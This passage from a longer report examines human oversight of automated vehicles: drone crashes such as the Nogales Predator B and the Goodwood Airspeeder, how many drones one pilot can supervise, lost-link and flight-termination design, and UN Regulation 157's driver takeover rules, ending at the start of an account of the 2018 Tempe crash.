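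Instead, the two men deliberately cut the aircraft's radio link. Their accounts differ over whose idea it was, but the technician switched off the transmitter. They expected the aircraft to start its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and circle until someone regained contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. It was also switching off equipment to save its battery, including the back-up satellite control link, which the automatic restart needed. The aircraft sank below the radio horizon, and no one could reach it again. Searchers found the wreck at about 6:30.

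The pilot phoned an instructor, who came over from a hangar across the ramp, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the link was off and the aircraft was too low to recover, even though the information the pilot needed had been on the console from the first second.

Before the switch, the autopilot was holding the aircraft's height, speed and heading, and the frozen screen on the ground did not affect this. Nothing on the aircraft required the pilot to hurry, so the pilot would probably have had time to run through the five-item checklist. The takeover caused the emergency, and cutting the link then removed the means of correcting it.

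The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. It listed the repeated console lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's weak supervision of the programme as contributing factors. The log showed 16 lock-ups since December 2005. The two before this flight had delayed its take-off, and technicians had responded by swapping circuit boards between the consoles.

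The pilot had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the earlier Predator A, but only 27 on the Predator B. The Predator A's console had no such lever to match. The pilot had also not completed five training events, including the one on airborne handovers, and CBP had verbally approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the room. By the usual tests this person was in control, with legal responsibility, working equipment and thousands of hours of experience, but that experience did not include matching the lever.

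Better design could also have helped, at little cost compared with the price of a Predator B. A console that blocked the transfer of control until its levers matched would have prevented the mistake, and a distinct sound for engine failure would have given the crew a chance to understand what had happened.

### Other interventions that failed

A few months later, on 3 August 2006, an MQ-1 Predator crashed on a training flight at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, causing $1,436,765 in damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* attributes the crash to pilot error. While trying to retract the landing gear, the pilot pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The pilot understood the situation and had chosen the right action, but the controls made it possible to confuse a routine command with a catastrophic one.

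In June 2018 a British Army Watchkeeper drone touched down in west Wales, but its system did not register the contact and began an automatic go-around. After seeing the aircraft leave the runway, the crew cut the engine, not realising that it was already climbing away. It crashed into trees beyond the airfield. A military inquiry found that the aircraft could have completed the go-around if the crew had not intervened. Cutting the engine would have made sense if the drone had been rolling across the grass, but the crew's picture of the flight was a few seconds out of date and the drone was 50 feet up.

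In the more recent case, the pilot did not step in soon enough. On 14 July 2023 an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over the harbour in Melbourne's Docklands and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind at show height was stronger than the drones could handle and that the remote pilot, who had a heavy workload, had not recognised this. In too much wind, a pilot can decide not to launch or can land early. Once the wind is too strong for the drones to fly against, they cannot carry out a "return home" command.

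The Dallas pilot who brought a drone back when the wind rose just after take-off faced a much easier version of the problem the Melbourne pilot had with 500 drones. One drone was in difficulty, it was still close to its launch site, and the pilot noticed in time.

### The arithmetic of one person and many drones

Companies want each pilot to supervise many drones, because a pilot's salary spread over one drone makes a parcel expensive. Robotics researchers have a simple formula, called fan-out, for the largest number one person can handle:

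aircraft per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can fly acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the pilot needs to deal with it. If a drone needs 30 seconds of help and can then fly alone for 570 seconds, the pilot can help 19 other drones for 30 seconds each in that time, for a total of 20.

The formula works if drones need help one at a time on a schedule, but real drones need it whenever something goes wrong. If a pilot supervises ten drones, half the formula's limit, and each needs 30 seconds of help at a random moment once every ten minutes, the pilot is busy only half the time. But each drone takes up 5% of the pilot's time, so a drone that needs help will have to wait about 45% of the time because the pilot is helping one of the other nine.

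If help always takes exactly 30 seconds, calls that have to wait do so for nearly 30 seconds on average. In 30 seconds, a delivery drone flying at 60 miles per hour covers half a mile. For only one call in ten to wait, the pilot could supervise just three drones rather than 20, since each of the other two would need help 5% of the time.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones get into trouble independently. Ten drones over the same suburb share the weather, the mobile network and the satellite signal. If a gust front reaches them all at once, the last drone waits four and a half minutes while the pilot deals with the other nine.

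The formula also omits the time a pilot needs to work out what is happening to a drone before helping it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Paul Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to the model, covering the time to switch attention, the time spent in the queue and the time lost because the operator had not noticed a problem. In their simulation, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even when the software did nearly everything and the operator handled only exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

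The sensible number of drones per pilot depends heavily on what the drones need help with. If waiting is harmless, as when a drone on its pad reports a dirty sensor, one pilot can supervise dozens. If a drone needs help avoiding a helicopter, a 45% chance that the pilot is busy is unacceptable, and the drone has to avoid the helicopter by itself.

### What the trials found

*Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes an FAA-funded project to work out how many drones one pilot could supervise. The engineering firm Anzen Unmanned worked with Asylon, whose drones patrol warehouses and other private sites. The team listed everything a remote operator must do, including regular scans of each drone's systems, the surrounding airspace and the weather. It gave each scan a deadline and assumed that a person does one task at a time and has to restart any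 interrupted task from the beginning. It then built timelines for increasing numbers of drones and found that the scans fitted for up to six.

Fan-out counts only the time a drone needs help. In Anzen's analysis, the scans a pilot makes to stay aware of each flight used up the available time. An operator could have the capacity to help a seventh drone by that measure, but no time to notice that it needed help.

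The team tested the figure in a simulator, where seven operators ran 26 scenarios, and then in flight tests. Operators in Pennsylvania supervised up to six aircraft at once, two or three of them real and the rest simulated. The scenarios included a lost command link, a failed internet connection and conflicts with other aircraft affecting three drones. In one, a monitor failed and the operator had to transfer a drone, roughly the situation at Sierra Vista in 2006. The team rated this scenario only 4 out of 10 for difficulty. Ljungren reports that all the crews met their goals with one operator supervising six drones, and that the workload was manageable even when unplanned air traffic added to it.

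The result is encouraging, with some reservations. One operator in the flight tests had only 35 hours of drone flying, so the ratio did not depend on having veteran operators. But each real drone had a safety pilot beside it, the crews knew they were in a test, and the drones descended automatically when a crewed aircraft broadcasting its position came too close. The company whose system was being tested also supplied most of the operators.

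Research by Wing and Oregon State University suggests that pilots can supervise larger numbers of drones. Julie Adams presented it at the Langley meeting, and Aptima summarised it. Pilots supervised flights from between 10 and 24 "nests", the sites from which Wing's drones take off. They handled bad weather and had to resolve one or two conflicts with other aircraft by hand. Their workload stayed low to moderate regardless of the number of nests and drones. Their situation awareness improved slightly with more drones in the air, as one would expect from the regulators' remark about regular tasks.

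When two conflicts arose, however, the pilots' measured workload was at its lowest while their situation awareness fell. A regulator who looked only at workload would have called that the easiest condition, but low workload can also mean that the person has missed part of the task. The trials found no harm to performance, though the drop in awareness might have caused some if a pilot had faced a third problem.

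Wing's and Asylon's ratios differ mainly because their operators do different jobs. A Wing pilot has no video to watch, while an Asylon operator supervises the flights, watches video from every drone for intruders, and turns the cameras to follow them. A ratio from one business shouldn't be applied to the other, even if the aircraft were identical.

### What regulators allow

Section 107.35 of Part 107 forbids a person to fly, act as remote pilot for or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. An operator who wants more must ask the FAA for a waiver and show that the flights would be safe, as Anzen's team did before its tests. Wing's 2025 waiver, which set a limit of 50, was one of these. The FAA runs larger delivery operations under Part 135, its rules for charter airlines and other small air carriers, with exemptions. Tim Beglau of the FAA told the Langley meeting that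 seven companies were delivering by drone this way. When the agency considers how many aircraft a person may be responsible for, it looks at how people and software handle emergencies, how they share information, and how closely a person has to monitor each drone.

The number of drones per person varies widely. At the same meeting, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol said that one person typically supervises four drones in European operations, and that some companies reach ten beyond visual line of sight. European authorities set the ratio case by case, based on the operator's risk assessment, which must account for the workload in an emergency as well as in normal flight.

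| Where | Drones per person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 107 | 1 | Unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| United States, Wing's 2025 waiver | 50 | Areas closed to the public, May to August 2025 |
| Canada | 5 | One control station, drones in sight |
| New Zealand | 3 | Crop treatment at low height |
| Europe, typical | 4 | Approved risk assessment |
| Europe, some operators | 10 | Beyond visual line of sight |
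| Europe, one light show | 300 | Two pilots for 600 drones, with four observers and a project manager |

The drones in the light show fly one choreographed plan in one place, so for most purposes the pilots supervise a single object, and the show is less of an outlier than it looks. The pilots can stop the show, but they could not usefully take over an individual drone.

The proposed Part 108 would not set a general ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a company that trains drone pilots, the manufacturer's operating instructions would have to state the ratio. The proposal would limit operators with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, to 100 aircraft for parcel delivery, 25 for surveying and 10 for farming. Certificates, the other kind, would involve closer FAA scrutiny but would often remove those caps.

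A fleet cap does not limit how many drones one person supervises. A delivery company with a permit for 100 drones could have a manual that allows one coordinator for all of them. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case, which leaves the agency some room to refuse an implausible ratio of drones to coordinators.

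The manufacturer knows best how often its drones need help and for how long. But it sells more drones if the ratio of drones to supervisors is high, and it cannot know whether a customer will fly over one windy suburb or across five states. The queue example suggests a better rule, in which the manufacturer would publish how often a drone calls for help, how long the help takes and how long a call can safely wait. Each operator would then work out its own ratio from those figures and its own conditions, and the FAA could check the figures against flight records.

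Large changes before publication look unlikely. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the public version is "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

### Sharing drones among several people

A company can let a team of pilots share all its drones instead of giving each pilot a fixed set. Engineers call this *m:N*, for *m* people and *N* aircraft. Suppose two pilots, each with ten of the drones in the example, pool their twenty. Each pilot is still busy half the time, but a call now has to wait only if both are busy at once. By the standard queueing formula, the share of calls that wait falls from about a half to about a third, and the average wait falls by two thirds.

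Sharing a fleet requires pilots to hand drones over to each other, the operation that went wrong at Sierra Vista. The pilot who is free may know nothing about the drone that needs help. NASA engineers at Langley have been writing a plan for moving from one pilot per drone to shared fleets, which Mike Politowicz presented to the working group. Its main principle is to hand off an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it while others look after the rest. Whether to hand over depends partly on how long the problem will take. Giving a quick command is easier than handing the drone over, but a drone that needs watching for ten minutes would take its pilot away from all the others.

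Alternatively, the pilot could keep the failing drone and hand over the healthy ones. The pilot who noticed the problem knows most about it, and a colleague can take over nine routine flights with much less explanation than one failing aircraft. This would suit a fault that is developing fast. However, it moves more aircraft, and each transfer risks selecting the wrong drone or leaving a setting unmatched. NASA's approach moves only the failing one, but the new pilot must learn the situation from scratch and so needs a good display and a proper briefing.

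Adding a second person does not automatically help either. Hately told the meeting that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations because nobody had clearly defined their roles. If each person assumes the other is dealing with an alert, the drone can get less supervision than one overworked pilot would have given it.

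## What a drone does when nobody can intervene

Better staffing doesn't help once the command link has failed, because no pilot can then reach the drone. No radio can guarantee an unbroken link, so rules could not sensibly require one, and they allow for its loss in different ways. The EU's open-category rule makes an exception for a lost link. Canada's section 901.32 covers only the system's design, which a broken link does not change. Under Part 107 in the United States, the remote pilot should have prepared for a loss of control.

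Engineers also plan for lost links. Coldsnow and colleagues rated the hazards of their beyond-visual-line-of-sight (BVLOS) flights before adding any protections, on a scale where severity I was the worst. They rated the loss of every command link at severity IV and a drone flying off the test range at severity II, and they expected to lose the links more often than they expected a drone to leave the range. Losing the link is fairly ordinary if the drone then does something predictable.

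### From a broken link to a landing

The control station sends the drone short messages at regular intervals, even when the pilot is doing nothing. If the autopilot receives none for longer than a set limit, it treats the link as lost. With a short limit, a delivery drone might turn back whenever it passed behind a tower block. A drone flying at 60 miles per hour with a ten-second limit covers about 270 metres before its lost-link procedure starts. Many autopilots then hold position for a few more seconds in case the link returns.

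The link can also fail in only one direction. If the uplink fails, the pilot's screen still shows a normal flight, and the pilot may discover the fault only when a command has no effect. If the downlink fails, the screen freezes while the drone continues its planned flight. The pilot can then switch off the transmitter to start the lost-link procedure, as the crew did near Nogales.

What the drone does next depends on settings that somebody chose before take-off:

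| Response | Where it works | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The route soon leaves a gap in radio coverage | The drone flies on towards whatever the pilot wanted to avoid |
| Hover | The interruption is short | The battery runs down and the drone has to land where it is |
| Return home | The way back is clear and the battery is sufficient | A headwind drains the battery, or the climb to the return height takes the drone into other traffic |
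| Land at once | The ground below is empty | The ground below is a road or a river |

Operators often combine these, for example by having the drone hover for 30 seconds, return home, and land early if the battery runs low.

To return home, a drone also needs to determine its position. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a DJI Matrice 600 that had a positioning error and switched to manual mode. According to AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report on another accident that also reviews earlier ones, the drone was out of sight by the time the pilot realised that it was not responding to "return to home". It drifted with the wind, hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden. A lost link did not cause this accident, but a drone with the same fault and no link could not have flown home either.

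The pilot still has work to do during a lost link. EASA's training guidance includes following the lost-link procedure among the emergency skills. This might mean clearing people from the landing site, watching for the drone, and warning other airspace users.

### Is the flight home autonomous?

While the drone flies itself home, the remote pilot cannot intervene, so the flight fits Article 2(17)'s definition of an autonomous operation. The CAA's guidance nevertheless does not count an automatic return home as autonomous, because it is a pre-programmed emergency procedure.

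The best argument for the exclusion is that, without it, a manufacturer could avoid the "autonomous" label only by building a drone that fell when the link failed. Rewarding that design would make people on the ground less safe.

An early EU draft, EASA's *UAS operations in the 'open' and 'specific' categories*, worded the exclusion differently, leaving out flight phases in which the remote pilot "loses the ability to intervene", for example after an emergency procedure starts. A pilot can't lose an ability they never had, so this wording would not exclude a drone built without controls. Because the draft refers to phases, a few minutes without a link would not change the status of the whole flight.

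On its own, though, "loses" is too generous, because it would excuse a company that planned to fly every drone out of radio range five minutes after take-off. The CAA's word "emergency" helps to exclude that case, since a planned loss is hardly an emergency, so a sensible test would use both wordings.

Even a good test determines only the legal category. EASA's concern about unverified software in the open category applies equally to an ordinary drone flying itself home. In December 2021 the CAA acknowledged that return-home modes were not yet subject to certification, according to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* (2025), which collects replies to the investigators' recommendations.

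Whether a lost-link procedure is only for emergencies depends on how often the software flies alone. Suppose one flight in 200 loses its link for four minutes out of twenty. Nobody can then intervene for 0.1% of the drones' total flying time. If a fleet on a patchy mobile network loses its link for the same four minutes on one flight in five, the figure is 4%, and the procedure is hard to describe as an emergency measure. A regulator could check this from operators' link records.

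### Warning everyone else

A pilot who has lost control of a drone can still warn others so they can keep clear of it. Under section 901.15 of Canada's aviation regulations, if a drone is no longer under the pilot's control and "inadvertently enters or is likely to enter" controlled airspace, the pilot must ensure that the air traffic services unit or other agency responsible for that airspace is notified immediately. A colleague can make the call, and if the drone is likely to enter the airspace, the call must come before it does. The section does not list what to report, but a controller would presumably want the drone's last position, height and direction, and how long its battery or fuel will last.

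The Government of Canada defines a "fly-away" as a lost link after which the drone also stops following its pre-programmed procedures or behaving predictably. Section 901.15 does not use that term, so it seems to cover a drone that is following its lost-link procedure, if its return route is likely to take it into controlled airspace by accident.

A stray drone can stay in the air for a long time. In May 2020 a 25-kilogram experimental drone flew away during a test in Latvia with enough fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport while they looked for it, and searchers found it 13 days later in a tree.

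### Geofences and buffers

Operators use a geofence to keep a drone inside its permitted area even without a link to the pilot. The autopilot compares the drone's position with a boundary stored on board. At the boundary it can warn the pilot, stop, turn back or end the flight, depending on its settings. EU law also defines a weaker function, geo-awareness, which alerts the pilot to a possible breach of an airspace limit. The pilot then has to prevent the breach, which isn't possible if the link is lost.

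A moving drone also needs room beyond the boundary. Canada's regulations describe three areas. The drone is supposed to stay in the "flight geography". Around it is a "contingency volume", where contingency procedures should bring the drone back or end the flight safely. Outside that is a "ground risk buffer" at least as wide as the flight's planned maximum altitude.

That minimum suits slow drones better than fast ones. Ignoring air resistance, a drone whose motors stop at 120 metres takes just under five seconds to fall. If it was flying at 20 metres per second, it lands about 99 metres away, inside a 120-metre buffer, but at 30 metres per second it lands about 148 metres away. Air resistance shortens the distance and a tailwind lengthens it, so the operator of a fast drone should choose a wider buffer than the minimum.

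A geofence also depends on accurate navigation. The AAIB reports that on 11 December 2025 a navigation module fault caused a fixed-wing drone to leave its geofenced area during a test flight over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in southern England. The crew lost command of the drone, but the flight ended only after they had confirmed it was over a safe area, so some means of ending the flight evidently still worked. The operator has since added a clearer pilot alert and software that can switch to other navigation sources.

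### Ending the flight

Flight termination is the last resort when a drone doesn't respond to its pilot or follow its procedures. A stop command sent over the ordinary command link will fail in many of the cases where it is needed, so designers give termination its own radio channel and power supply, and a way to stop the motors that doesn't depend on the autopilot.

Suppose the command link fails on one flight in 1,000, and the stop channel, which uses a second radio, fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen on one flight in 100,000. If the same knock or burst of interference can disable both, they could fail together on close to one flight in 1,000, and the second radio would add very little protection.

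An independent channel can also allow a less drastic intervention. Coldsnow and colleagues required a separate system that could interrupt commands from the experimental onboard autonomy, so that if the software misbehaved, the crew could cut it off and keep the basic flight controls working.

Terminating a flight can kill people on the ground. According to an industrial safety tool cited by the AAIB, a blunt five-kilogram object falling about three metres, with roughly 140 joules of energy, could kill a person wearing a hard hat. In July 2020 a drone filming a fire in Shetland became unresponsive and fell 150 feet, reportedly just missing a paramedic. Deliberately cutting the motors at the same spot would have been just as dangerous.

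### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

The kill switch on the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II had its own radio frequency, but the switch did not work. The Australian company Alauda had built the 95-kilogram, three-metre-long quadcopter as a smaller version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. On 4 July 2019 it demonstrated the drone at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England to about 200 guests, most of them on a roof terrace. A public event with a reported 35,000 visitors was taking place about a mile away.

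The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not have a geofence or a return-home function. If the command link failed, the software would level the drone and freeze the throttle at its last setting. Alauda preferred this to an immediate crash because it gave the pilot a chance to regain the link. If the pilot could not regain it, a colleague would type a command on a laptop. A transmitter hanging from the laptop's USB cable would then signal a relay on the drone to cut power to the flight controller.

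About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off during a turn without a command from the pilot. The pilot immediately told the colleague, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The throttle had frozen at a setting that made the drone climb, initially at about 2,000 feet per minute. The drone reached roughly 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before its battery ran down. It then fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses with about 24,800 joules of energy, about 177 times the amount the AAIB cited as potentially fatal. Nobody was hurt.

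The pilot told the guests to take cover and informed the aerodrome's operations manager. The manager told the flight information officer, who warned the national air traffic service. Canada's section 901.15 requires this kind of warning. The controlled airspace started at about 6,500 feet, so at the drone's initial rate of climb they had a little over three minutes to give the warning.

The AAIB concluded that the link had failed, probably because of radio interference or a fault in the onboard control system. It could not establish which, or why the kill switch had failed. Investigators found a relay and a power lead detached from the switch's circuit board, but the crash may have detached them. The switch worked in every test after they were reattached.

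The two systems were less independent than their separate frequencies and batteries suggested. They shared a box from another Airspeeder that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected the box in detail. The team had surveyed the site's radio reception for the flight controls but not for the kill switch. The switch had no return signal, so if it failed after the pre-flight check, nobody would know until they needed it.

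The relay's wiring made this worse, because it kept the flight controller powered if the kill switch died. Alauda had chosen this so that a faulty switch would not bring the drone down. The AAIB argued that cutting the power in that case would have been safer over a cleared display area. It also thought the switch should have operated automatically as soon as the link failed.

| What fails | The Airspeeder as built | With both of the AAIB's changes |
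|---|---|---|
| Kill switch only | Flies normally, and nobody knows | Falls at once |
| Command link only | Holds its last throttle setting until someone uses the switch | Falls at once |
| Both | Flies until the battery is empty | Falls at once |

Under the AAIB's arrangement, a brief fault destroys the aircraft and endangers anyone below. An unwanted shutdown brought down a Phoenix Wings Orca near Coventry on 25 March 2025. The AAIB attributed the crash to a software bug combined with a safety pilot's hand controller that was still in the "disarm" position at takeoff. The drone came down in woodland on its way to a landing site beside a hospital.

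The CAA had approved the Goodwood flight without inspecting the drone, reasoning that the kill switch would bring it down inside the cleared area. It calculated that a drone flying at 11 metres per second and a height of 20 metres would land 22 metres further on, but left out the time people need to react. The AAIB calculated that, at the edge of the display area, the colleague would have had 2.1 seconds to keep the drone from landing beyond the safety buffer and 4.8 seconds to keep it from reaching the guests' terrace.

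Alauda's written procedure could not have met those limits. The pilot was to call "DARK" repeatedly over the radio, try to reconnect by moving closer, and only then call "kill". The drone also reached an estimated 25 metres per second during the display, fast enough to travel 50 metres after an instant power cut.

The CAA took a firmer view in 2021. According to the AAIB's record of its replies, it said it was unlikely to accept a safety feature that somebody had to trigger by radio, and would accept only systems that fail safe or activate when the link is lost. But in December 2022 it confirmed that operators did not have to fit a safety system, although its guidance now gave examples of such systems. The AAIB judged that reply adequate. It also accepted that the CAA had not set a minimum standard for these systems, in part because it expected the UK's planned risk-assessment method to serve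 the same purpose. It was not satisfied with the CAA's response on radio surveys, because the CAA still did not have to review them before a flight.

### Whether a fallback adds to human control

A fallback can extend a pilot's control into the minutes when the link is down. Suppose a surveyor sets the drone's return height above the tallest crane on a site and its landing point away from the footpath. The surveyor has made much the same decision in advance that a pilot with a working link would make, and can take over again when the link returns. But the surveyor cannot plan for a helicopter that arrives after the link has failed.

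If the surveyor leaves the factory settings unchanged, the manufacturer has in effect made that decision without seeing the crane. The drone may behave well, but nobody responsible for the flight chose what it does. A rule that requires a fallback therefore adds more human control if it also requires the operator to set and check the fallback for each site.

The CAA's 2021 position goes further by replacing a human decision with an automatic one. This would have been an improvement at Goodwood, where the person with the switch could not use it and the ground below was supposed to be clear. Over a town, dropping the drone at once could be the worst choice. On Salisbury Plain, somebody could wait until the drone was over a safe area. An automatic system that cannot assess what is below should at least try a controlled landing before it cuts the motors. Automated cars do something similar when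 a driver does not respond, attempting a "minimal risk manoeuvre" such as a controlled stop.

Regulators should also be careful about treating a good fallback as a reason to assign each pilot more drones. A fallback may justify a longer wait for help when a link fails, because the drone can operate safely without a pilot for a while. It does not help when the link is working but the software has missed a problem that only the pilot may be able to notice.

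## How automated cars hand control back to a driver

The person who may have to take over an automated car is usually inside it, so no command link is needed. However, that person may be reading or half asleep. Regulators have specified, in more detail than any drone rules do, how the software must prompt the driver, how long it must wait, and which hand or foot movements count as taking over.

### Who has to watch the road

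SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver may stop watching the road but must respond when the car prompts them to take over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules call this person a "fallback-ready user". A level 4 car can reach a safe stop without anyone's help, but only in the conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limit.

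Levels 2 and 3 correspond roughly to the FAA's supervised and alternative categories. Handing back control is hardest at level 3, because the driver may look away but must still be ready to take over.

### Ten seconds and what follows them

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function that holds a car in its lane and controls its speed. Drivers can use it only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited it to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The figures below come from that series. A later supplement dealt mainly with lane changes and engine-start terminology, according to *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), an entry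 on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks or heavy rain, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving itself during the demand.

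| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Steps up the warning and adds vibration, if it has not done so already |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre* if the driver has not responded |
| After that | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |

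A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in the ten seconds it waits for the driver to take over, and another 163 metres if it then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore alert the driver at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down while it waits. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver before it starts the manoeuvre. The rule doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds to avoid a hazard, or require the driver to be ready by then. The regulation allows the manoeuvre to begin at once if there is a severe failure of the system or the car. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe.

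The handover procedure does not cover sudden hazards. If gentle braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre by itself, braking as hard as necessary or swerving. The drone that met a crane with six seconds to spare would have needed an equivalent manoeuvre, because a ten-second handover request would have taken too long.

After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car stays where it is until somebody moves it manually, and the driver can't switch the system back on until the next engine start. This discourages drivers from treating the automatic stop as a convenience.

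### Checking that somebody is there

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. While the driver is seated, it looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two such signs have separately shown that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, the car must give a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

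Suppose a driver faints just after showing the required signs. In the slowest case the regulation permits, 30 seconds pass before the warning, 15 more before the transition demand, and another 10 before the car may begin stopping. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. A manufacturer can make the system react sooner, for example when the driver's eyes stay closed. The permitted timings are tolerable only because the car is supposed to be able to drive safely without the driver.

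### Which inputs count as an override

Regulation 157 defines an override as a driver's input to a control that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. Switching the system off is a separate step. A driver can therefore override one part of the driving while the software handles the rest.

| What the driver does | Immediate effect | Does the system switch off? |
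|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel firmly while holding it | Overrides the steering | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the system, hands on the wheel | Overrides the speed control | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | Overrides the speed control, while the car still steers | No, but a transition demand begins |
| Accelerates, hands off the wheel | May override the speed control, within safe limits | No, but a transition demand begins |
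| Uses the indicator | None on the car's movement | No, but a transition demand begins |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, and is attentive | Takes back the driving | Yes |
| Uses the off switch | Takes back the driving | Yes, if the driver is in control of the steering |

The two rows on braking show why override is separate from switching off. When a driver brakes hard with both hands off the wheel, the car brakes, but nobody would be steering if the system also switched off.

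The regulation also guards against accidental inputs. A steering input counts only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, so that a light knock on the wheel is ignored. The threshold varies with how attentive the driver seems. The off switch might need a double press. A driver counts as attentive after meeting just one criterion, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or looking in the mirrors. That shows where the driver is looking, but a driver can look at a closed lane without yet understanding that it is closed.

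According to the introduction of the United Nations text, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed provisions allow exceptions. The system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

A driver who wakes with a start might pull the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. The car may override the steering, which is what most passengers would want. But a driver might instead swerve into a traffic cone to avoid a child, when the sensors have detected the cone but not the child.

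Regulation 157 gives more weight to the risk of a startled driver, whereas the FAA noted in 2016 that a compulsory geofence on a drone would need an override, for example if air traffic control had cleared the drone to enter. Both positions are reasonable for their setting, but if a law only requires an override "at any time", it is unclear which one its drafters had in mind.

### What the takeover experiments measured

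Christian Gold and colleagues tested short warnings in *"Take over!"* (2013). Drivers in a simulator did another task while the car drove itself, and the car warned them either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. A rule based on reaction time alone would therefore favor the less safe group.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. Those who had been reading took about 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of about 6.1.

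The slowest driver in that experiment would have taken over well after the ten-second mark. At 130 km/h, Regulation 157's sequence can end in a standstill after 19 seconds, so the car could already have stopped by then. But Eriksson and Stanton let drivers take over at their own pace, and some of the slow times probably reflect people finishing what they were doing. Gold and colleagues measured how drivers respond when they have to act quickly.

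*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, found that average takeover times were shorter when the situation was more urgent, when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They were longer when drivers held a device or did something that needed their eyes. Studies with longer average times also had a wider spread, so even a slightly longer average can mean that some drivers took over very late.

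The regulation's requirement to add sound or vibration to the visual warning fits these findings well. But its requirement to stop films and games covers only the car's own screens, so a driver can keep watching or playing on a phone.

All these times end when the driver does something, such as gripping the wheel or pressing the brake, but driving well again takes longer. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues studied drivers after the automation switched off, which happened either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers did better when they could expect the switch, but in both conditions they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

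A driver can therefore satisfy Regulation 157 in three seconds and still be driving badly half a minute later. The regulation partly addresses this by allowing the car to withdraw steering help gradually after the system switches off, and by requiring automatic emergency braking to stay on. A drone's autopilot could similarly help a pilot who switches to joysticks by limiting speed and bank angle for the first half-minute.

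Evidence from real roads has been harder to interpret. Until 2026, California made companies testing automated cars report every "disengagement", meaning each time the automated mode was switched off. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed serious failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when the driver is responding to a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably.

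The change removes a perverse incentive for companies to tell test drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in, which could improve the old figures. But the new figures depend on the company's own judgement of what counts as a failure, and they omit cases where a cautious driver took over in time to prevent one. Anyone designing a similar report for drones would face the same choice.

### The Tempe crash

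On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 43 miles per hour. Uber had assigned an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary, which is the kind of supervision that level 2 requires.

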